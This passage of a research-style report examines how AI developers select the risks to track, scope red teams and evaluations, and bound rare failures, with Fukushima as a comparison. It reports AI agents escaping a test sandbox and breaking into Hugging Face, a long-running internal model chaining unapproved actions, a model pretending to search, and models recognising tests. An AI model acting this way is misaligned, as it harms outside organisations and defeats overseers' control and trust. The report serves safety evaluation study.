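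OpenAI split its old autonomy category into three parts. It promoted self-improvement because it could rapidly accelerate AI capabilities in a way that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the Research Categories because its accounts of how they would lead to severe harm were not mature enough. This was a judgement about OpenAI's own understanding, which one would expect to be immature for a danger that has never occurred.

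Even so, the Research Categories are better than silently removing a danger. Anyone can see that sandbagging is on the list, read why it is not tracked and ask OpenAI what it has learned since. By contrast, OpenAI no longer promises under this framework to reassess persuasion.

### Which version applies now

The 2025 criteria were still in use in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its latest models, assesses the same three Tracked Categories. According to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and Astra, the stronger model, is also High for self-improvement.

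In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, and promised to update the framework. The next month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) could continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release in turn. These changes concern when OpenAI applies safeguards, and none of them replaces the five criteria.

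### How other developers choose

OpenAI took its criteria partly from Meta, according to a footnote in OpenAI's framework. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability isn't on that list, but Meta had a similar requirement for plausibility, which was that at least one threat scenario could be defined and simulated. Meta judged what was net new against the tools that existed in 2024, while OpenAI used 2021 as its baseline. A danger that became possible with ordinary tools in 2023 would therefore be net new for OpenAI but not for Meta. Only cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats qualified, so Meta's framework did not cover loss of control over an AI system.

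Anthropic has relied more on judgement than on a checklist. Its 2024 policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Cyber operations were under investigation but had no threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but it considered the capability too poorly understood to make a commitment about it. OpenAI reasoned similarly about autonomy. The February 2026 policy that replaced this version relies more on regular public reports in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models, including the risk that a model sabotages work it has been trusted with.

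Google DeepMind first studies how a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk area, then works out the minimum capability the model would need to play a part. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The two companies made opposite decisions about much the same technology. Google DeepMind's wording also shows that a company can commit to tracking severe manipulation without promising to track every misleading advertisement.

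### Two ways of identifying risks in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice leaves developers less choice. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign it to identify risks in two ways.

One is open-ended. The company lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then works out which are "systemic", meaning that they arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and could have large effects that spread widely. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk, but neither is required, so a slow, repairable harm that OpenAI's fifth criterion would exclude could stay on the list.

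The Code also has a fixed list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must treat these as systemic whatever their own analysis concludes. The fixed list prevents a developer from dismissing a known danger, while the open-ended process is supposed to find dangers that the drafters missed. Neither applies to companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025.

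OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its response to both the Code and California's SB-53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document nevertheless brings back risks that the older one had dropped or demoted.

| Danger | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | 2026 legal document |
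|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research Category | Listed, but the higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked, the rest in Research Categories | Listed, with tiers that are mostly exploratory |
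| Persuasion and manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Listed, without tiers |

The legal document also sets a much lower bar for severity. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Scenario B, with 200 deaths, would be too small for the Preparedness Framework but large enough for the legal document if all the deaths came from one incident.

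A danger can be on the list and still get little study. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It expects to deal with most of that risk by monitoring models after release. Monitoring may be sensible for influence campaigns, which investigators can observe while they are under way, but it offers less protection against a rare manipulation scenario that does its damage before anyone notices. The fixed list put manipulation back in the document, but without tests an assessor would still have little to say about it.

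The open-ended process seems to have added nothing, since OpenAI arrives at the four categories that the Code already required. OpenAI describes the process in nearly the same words as in its 2025 framework, as a holistic assessment that draws on research, outside experts and government advice, but it doesn't say which other risks it considered. The document is only a public summary of what OpenAI keeps for European regulators, so the full version may contain more.

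OpenAI's definition of loss of control also has a small gap. California's law covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI's definition includes the same four crimes but omits cyberattacks. Its reference to a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user" would cover many cyberattacks, but a model could attack an outside company without evading anyone's controls.

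### What independent reviewers found

SaferAI, whose review of twelve frameworks was discussed earlier, also gave each company an overall score, and the scores were low. In July 2025 Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The twelve scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would still score only 52%.

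These figures combine risk identification with analysis, treatment and governance, and a company could do well in one area and badly in another. On identification, the reviewers found that nearly every company lacked a systematic way to look for unknown risks. Most also scored low on documenting why they had excluded a danger. The developers have mostly written down which risks they will watch for, with much less about how they would find risks missing from the list.

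Sam Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's 2025 framework with the AI risk repository and concluded that OpenAI asks for evaluations of only a small minority of the risks in it. This is true, but it is a weak criticism on its own, because many of the entries concern harms that nobody would expect a catastrophe policy to cover, and OpenAI deals with some of them elsewhere. It would be more useful to know which of the excluded risks have a catastrophic version, which a count of categories doesn't show.

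*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, found that cybersecurity was the only Tracked Category in which a High rating triggered safeguards against misalignment. It also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Both points became important in the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an isolated OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on several models, including OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) reported that the test was meant to measure the models' hacking ability and deliberately left off the safeguards used in its public products. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents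 to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI's list had covered the capability under cybersecurity, a Tracked Category, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra, which wasn't involved in the break-in, as the first model to receive a Critical rating, so neither model involved had one. The 2025 framework even describes something close to the pathway. It warns that OpenAI might be unable to keep track of its other risks if models could get past its isolation and monitoring and also act alone for long periods.

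The list covered harm during testing poorly. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework called for security controls during development, protection against misuse before public release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A test is not clearly a public release or a large-scale internal deployment. Only a Critical rating required the full set of safeguards during development. The rules allow OpenAI to include an unfinished model if it forecasts a severe risk, but they centre on models the company plans to use or sell, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype.

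The testing method made this gap worse. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out the most an attacker could get from it. This is good practice for estimating capability, but it means a model may have the fewest restraints when its developer knows least about what it can do. An assessor who treats a test only as a source of information about later risks will overlook that harm can start during the test itself.

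Some of the behaviour belonged to the lower tier. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were both Research Categories, so OpenAI had identified them but had not set a level at which either would require action by itself. But the potential response it listed for long-range autonomy was to require a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model was also High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

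The 2026 legal document has a similar limit. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm from developing a model, and its loss-of-control category includes a model escaping its developer's controls. But OpenAI applies the assessment process to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally. A prototype in a test could therefore fit the document's description of a danger and still not go through the process.

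Relevance criteria don't explain everything that went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. That decision depends on rules about when to stop a test. Stronger isolation might also have prevented the break-in under the same framework. The damage was far below the framework's threshold for severe harm, so the incident is a warning about how the catastrophe OpenAI set out to prevent could happen, not an example of it.

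OpenAI's later changes suggest that timing was a weakness. OpenAI explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations with models at Sol's level or above. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

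### The case for narrow criteria

Tracking a danger properly takes a lot of work, because staff have to describe the pathways, build tests, choose thresholds, run the tests on every major model and prepare safeguards. A team of 24 could put eight people on each of three categories, or one person on each of the 24 risk categories in the AI risk repository. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for its high severity threshold, arguing that it ensures the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

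A narrow commitment is also easier to enforce. If a company promises to hold back a model once it can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, outsiders can ask for the test results and argue about them. Without an agreed test for dangerous persuasion, nobody could show that the company had broken a promise to prevent it. The measurability criterion makes most sense as a condition for promises that outsiders are meant to enforce.

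In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests of Astra that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had not shown that the model was Critical. But because it had a written threshold for cyber capability, it announced stricter controls the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. No persuasion result could have triggered the same response, because by then OpenAI had no threshold for persuasion.

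Enforcement has a weak point, however. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, which let OpenAI write part of the standard when it already had a model to which the standard applied. Another difficulty is that SB-53 fines developers for violating their published frameworks, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less, and strict relevance criteria are a respectable way to do that.

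The case for narrowness is therefore a good reason to limit which dangers carry binding thresholds, but a much weaker reason to leave a danger off the list, since listing it and reviewing it occasionally take very little of the team's time. OpenAI's Research Categories come close to this division, but the company has not said what would move a danger from there to a Tracked Category. For autonomous replication and adaptation, that move is the only response OpenAI lists, and it gives no date or test result that would require it.

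## Choosing what red teams and evaluations test

Once an AI developer decides to track a danger, it still has to choose which versions of that danger to test for. Developers mainly use red teams, which are groups of people or automated systems that try to make a model behave harmfully, and evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of tests run on one model after another. If neither covers a scenario, the people deciding whether to release the model have no test results for it, and they may wrongly treat good results on other scenarios as evidence that the model is safe in this one.

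### Setting a red team's scope

Before a red team starts work, someone chooses which harms it will look for, which version of the model it will test, what access and how much time it will have, who the testers will be, and what will count as a finding, and each of these choices excludes some scenarios.

The list of harms is the most visible of these choices. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an automated red team on Anthropic's models. They picked ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each one. Those 1.9 million requests couldn't show how the models would respond to questions about making any other substance. The list was enough for their aim of testing a forecasting method, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would need a broader one.

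Developers usually choose what to test from their threat models, which describe how harm could occur. At OpenAI, an internal committee approves the threat models, and Stelling and colleagues note that no third party validates them. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a red team may start from a list with unnoticed gaps.

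The version of the model matters because safeguards and later training change its behaviour. A red team that tests only the public version, with its refusals in place, can miss what an attacker could do after getting past them, and one that tests only an early version will miss anything that later training introduces. OpenAI calls for the most capable settings as well as the version described earlier that almost never refuses. It also calls for further training if the company plans to let people download the model.

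Outside testers usually get less access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they can often only send the model messages and read its replies, and even that is at the developer's discretion. Because they can't examine the model's internal workings, they are poorly placed to study a model that hides what it can do. Developers also sometimes update a model during a test, which can invalidate the earlier results. Outsiders generally can't see how people use a model either, because, as OpenAI points out, real conversations are private.

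Time limits on testing exclude scenarios that develop slowly. Anthropic gave external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one week of access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). That is long enough to find obvious weaknesses with basic methods, but not to observe an agent that goes wrong after ten days of work or to run a laboratory study that takes a month to set up. However, longer access requires more supervision by the developer and may delay the release.

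Testers' backgrounds affect what they notice. A virologist may recognise a useful hint in a reply that a programmer would miss. Automated testers also leave gaps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used the AI model Grok-3 to reword 313 harmful questions. Grok-3 refused to reword four questions about biosecurity, leaving 309 for the experiment. Losing four questions barely affects an average, but all four came from a field where the worst outcomes are among the most severe. The paper reports the omission, so readers can allow for it.

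Finally, someone decides what counts as a finding. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, so the same information in different words didn't count. They chose this measure because it takes little computation, and checked it with a broader one on a smaller scale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether teams of AI agents leak private information. Testers who looked only at the team's final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations, because agents also leaked information in messages to one another. A rule that counts only completed harm similarly misses tail scenarios, because it discards an attack that succeeded at four of five steps.

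Even a well-scoped red team can't show how likely a failure is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red teams concentrate on inputs that cause failures, which shows how a model fails but not how often it would fail in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong inputs.

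### What gets into an evaluation suite

OpenAI's framework divides tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated and measure stand-ins for a dangerous capability. "Deep dives" include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside assessments. Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations, but only some get a deep dive. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

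ToolEmu, a published test of how AI agents use software tools, has a language model imitate the tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that this takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real test environment, so a team could run about 32 imitation tests in the time one real test takes. The imitation tests are less accurate, however. Human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be real-world risks.

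Automatic scoring favours questions with clear answers. It is easy to write a program that checks whether an agent sent a forbidden email, but much harder to write one that recognises when fifty agents, working together for a month, have left a hospital dependent on records nobody can verify.

There are good reasons for these preferences. A repeatable test lets a developer compare this month's model with last month's, and lets outsiders check the result. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) warn that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did begin in a test. But pathways that are slow, or that involve many steps or many agents, tend to be expensive to test, hard to repeat and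 hard to score.

The survey of agent benchmarks shows the result. (A benchmark is a published set of tests with fixed scoring.) It covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026:

| Design choice | Benchmarks out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Run the agent in a simplified, closed-off environment | 34 |
| Score by fixed rules | 28 |
| Give the agent only a limited set of tools | 26 |
| Judge single actions | 16 |
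| Use a more realistic or live environment | 5 |
| Look for underlying tendencies | 3 |

Nine of the 40 benchmarks in the survey deal mainly with risks from groups of agents, more than deal with any other type of risk. However, all nine use closed-off environments and limited tools, and none tests whether one agent's failure spreads to others or whether harmful coordination develops over a long period. None of the 40 systematically measures how safety changes during a long interaction. For example, an agent with a long task has to summarise its earlier work to save space, and the summary may omit a safety instruction. The survey cites real incidents of this, but no benchmark tests for it.

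A group of agents may be less safe than its individual members. In one experiment the survey describes, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally managed team.

Developers' private test suites may be broader, but they also have gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Some of the steps looked acceptable individually but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access with monitoring that follows the whole sequence of actions.

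OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should also release models gradually and watch them closely. This approach, like OpenAI's plan to monitor for manipulation after release, suits failures that people can notice and undo, but not a sudden catastrophe.

### Studies of what the tests leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks defined in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers anticipate but don't yet understand well. Five draw on problems documented elsewhere in machine learning, and two look for unforeseen behaviour.

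About 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. On a pass/fail test, an insult and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. In 1,000 tests, a model that gives such instructions once can therefore score better than one that produces ten insults. Only 72 benchmarks state which risks they don't cover, so readers of the other 138 have to work out the omissions themselves.

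*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice. The model classified none as dealing with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. However, 89% of the questions came from two benchmarks, a general-knowledge exam and a test of social bias, neither designed to detect self-replication. The result shows that a developer can't meet the Code with popular general-purpose benchmarks alone, but it doesn't mean that no tests for loss of control exist. The survey of agent benchmarks found six on autonomy and control, including one on self-replication, all from 2025 or 2026.

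Testing for a danger may also be less conclusive than it seems. The agent survey compared how four safety benchmarks ranked twelve models. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect, no better than chance. Some disagreement is natural, because the benchmarks cover different risks. But two of them measure the same thing, whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed essentially every case on one and none of 50 cases on the other. A developer who ran only the second could stop investigating a problem that the first would have shown to be urgent. Such extreme scores may partly reflect how the researchers set up the tests, which is another reason not to rely on a single one.

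### When testing stops

OpenAI gives each scalable evaluation an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below these thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that its capability is neither High nor Critical and recommend "no further action". The group can also order a deep dive.

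A false alarm is easier to discover than a miss, because nobody has to re-examine a model that scores below the threshold. Suppose the automated tests catch 90% of the models that really are High, and the committee orders deep dives only on models that score above the threshold. It will miss the other 10%, however good the deep dives are. If it also ordered deep dives on a random fifth of the low scorers, and those deep dives were always correct, it would still miss 8%, but it would learn how often its automated tests were wrong. OpenAI mentions periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which would serve this purpose if they included low scorers.

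Outside testing can depend on the same scores. OpenAI works with third parties when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, for example because of the first results. A mistakenly low score could therefore also lead OpenAI not to bring in outside testers, who are the people most likely to question the score.

A footnote in the framework covers models that OpenAI derives from an existing one by distilling it (training a smaller model on its outputs), fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run). If OpenAI found that the original had not reached the High level, the derived model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

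The presumption is reasonable for quantizing, because storing numbers less precisely is unlikely to make a model more capable. It is weaker for fine-tuning, which people do to change a model's behaviour. The best evidence of a significant increase would also come from testing the derived model, and the footnote makes that testing less likely. The exception may therefore not apply until someone has done the testing anyway. And if the original passed by mistake, every model derived from it inherits the mistake. The provision matters less for OpenAI's strongest current models, since GPT-6.2 is already High or Critical in two categories.

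OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. That is a good reason to set an expiry date on any decision to take no further action.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests, chosen at random from the ways people will use a model, and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure is p per use, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

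(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. In 10 million uses, that allows up to 3,000 failures.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound isn't a prediction, and the true number of failures could be zero. Under the half-event convention that nuclear engineers used for solar flares, the estimate would be 500 failures in 10 million uses. (Williams and colleagues use almost the same convention for AI test results.) A model that fails this often has a 61% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

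Whether 3,000 possible failures matter depends on how much harm each could cause. If one failure in a million caused a catastrophe that killed a million people, the expected loss at the upper bound of 3,000 failures would be 3,000 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 3,000 deaths. So 10,000 tests without a failure are weak grounds for dropping a rare catastrophic scenario.

### When the tests don't resemble real use

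The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is rarely true. Suppose 1% of the 10 million uses are long agent sessions, and the model fails in 10% of them. That makes 10,000 failures, more than three times the upper bound. The model could still pass all 10,000 tests if they contain only short conversations. Testing more short conversations would lower the calculated bound without reducing the number of failures.

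Asking 100 questions 100 times each doesn't amount to 10,000 independent tests. If failure depends mainly on the question, the developer has closer to 100 tests, and even if the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can greatly change the chance of failure. They estimated that Phi-4, a small model, had a 5-in-a-trillion chance of answering a certain question harmfully, but a 1.5-in-1,000 chance when the same question was reworded in an ordinary way.

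A test set can also contain the right kinds of question in the wrong proportions. For each kind of harmful request, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Requests for sexual content are much more common, so the formula gives about 900 unrefused requests per 100,000 conversations, compared with about 1 for self-harm. (The paper gives about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) This weighting helps estimate how often failures occur, but on its own it would rank requests for biological weapons at the bottom because so few people make them.

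Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own past work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, zero failures in testing reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that evaluation designers now have a leading concern about models finding loopholes in their tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the more basic problem that many evaluations don't clearly define the property they are supposed to measure.

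OpenAI tests new models by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release. Across several releases, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

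The method also made one large error, predicting that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model, though they were more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

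Replaying old conversations is unlikely to reveal rare catastrophic behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also lack requests that people didn't make because earlier models couldn't fulfil them. OpenAI therefore recommends using replay alongside red teams and tests aimed at rare, severe behaviour.

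### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures without waiting to see one. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records.

For each question in a test set, the researchers estimate the chance that the model will give a harmful answer. That chance may be one in a million even if every answer they see is safe. They then take the ten questions with the highest chances and measure how quickly the chance rises as the questions become rarer. If p(n) is the chance for the worst 1 in n questions, they assume that

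−log p(n) = c × n⁻ᵃ

where c and a are constants fitted to those ten questions. In practice, this means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test questions:

| Questions | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) | Measured |
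| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) | Forecast |

The exponent falls by a third between the two measured rows, and the forecast assumes it falls by another third with each further row. Using the forecast, a developer who had seen no question with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance would expect one with a 1.7% chance once people had asked 100,000 questions.

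Jones and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from small sets of questions and checking them against results from larger sets. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of tests, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

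Some of the forecasts were probably very far off. The average error for the worst question was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of more than 3,000.

The forecasts also make the strong assumption that the test questions come from the same source as the questions people will ask later, so they don't account for attackers who change their approach after a refusal. Because the calculation uses only ten questions, an unlucky sample can distort it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of questions they started with. They expect the pattern to continue at larger scales, but no one has checked a 10,000-fold jump, from 1,000 questions to 10 million, against real data.

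Angell and colleagues later reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the probability that a question produces a harmful answer. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires full access to the model, and they tested it on small models and single questions. In one accuracy comparison, they left out questions that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so that comparison doesn't cover the rarest failures.

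Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst result on held-out questions with good accuracy. But they held out only about twice as many questions as they based the forecast on, and both sets came from rewordings of the same 309 questions.

Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's replies. They score a set of replies for severity, keep the inputs that produced the worst ones, generate similar inputs and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after three rounds a fifth of the replies exceed the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. With as few as 200 replies, they could estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Their inputs were artificial, and they warn against treating the results as rates for real use. The method also needs behaviour that worsens gradually, as answer length does. If a model behaves perfectly until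 it does something catastrophic, the severity scores can't show which inputs are closer to causing the failure.

The rarest failures remain the hardest to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that existing methods are fragile for very small probabilities and can give an estimate of zero. They propose a method that gives zero less often. An estimate of zero, like an expert's answer of 0%, removes the failure from an expected-loss calculation, however severe the failure would be. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare events without a second model by repeatedly shifting effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

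All these methods require someone to specify the failure first. Jones and colleagues could forecast how often a model would give instructions for any of their 19 substances, but would have needed a new set of questions for a twentieth substance.

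## Known hazards that were set aside

In several disasters outside AI, someone had described the failure in advance. The organisations involved knew of the hazard and did little about it, like the UK officials who rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016. Inquiries and courts later collected the emails, slides and calculations, so outsiders can trace how each hazard was set aside. They can rarely do this for an AI developer.

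### The Fukushima tsunami estimates

When the Tokyo electricity company TEPCO designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunami heights, and TEPCO raised its figure to 5.7 metres. The calculation assumed that no major tsunami-producing earthquake would start off the Fukushima coast. Later that year, the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that such an earthquake, of about magnitude 8, could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

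Okuyama (2026) uses court records in *TEPCO and its governance* to reconstruct how TEPCO handled the government's view. The company's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to adopt it. In spring 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The engineers began studying breakwaters and sea walls. But on 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the government's view and to keep the old design height until the society reported.

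Muto had postponed the question without rejecting the estimate, but he ordered no temporary protection. The engineers' manager later described the decision as buying time. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), TEPCO staff expected the study to last until 2012 and a new method to follow in 2013. The unfinished study then became a reason to take no other action. In 2009 the civil engineers wanted several departments to work together on flood protection. A colleague asked their manager whether he could expect busy manufacturers to design for a water level that nobody had settled, and he conceded that he could not.

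TEPCO treated the disagreement among experts in two incompatible ways. Its probability estimates included both views. *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, by Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, describes the method, which weights each rival hypothesis using a survey of tsunami and earthquake experts. A disputed view still affects the weighted average, as it would the arithmetic mean of a panel's estimates.

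TEPCO's design rules, however, called for a single height. With two hypotheses in dispute, managers kept the height from the older method, which gave the government's hypothesis no weight.

The averaged estimates would have kept the hazard under study. Okuyama reports how often TEPCO's calculations put a tsunami above the 10-metre ground level:

| Date of estimate | Frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres |
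|---|---|
| 2004 | Slightly less than once in 100,000 years |
| 2008 | Once in tens of thousands of years |
| End of 2010 | Slightly less than once in 10,000 years |

Engineers knew that water above that level would almost certainly disable the power supply and damage the reactor cores. Nuclear designers commonly ignore events expected less than once in a million years, but even the 2004 figure was nearly ten times that rate. Yet TEPCO had told the public that the reactors' containment would fail only 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years, an estimate that left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

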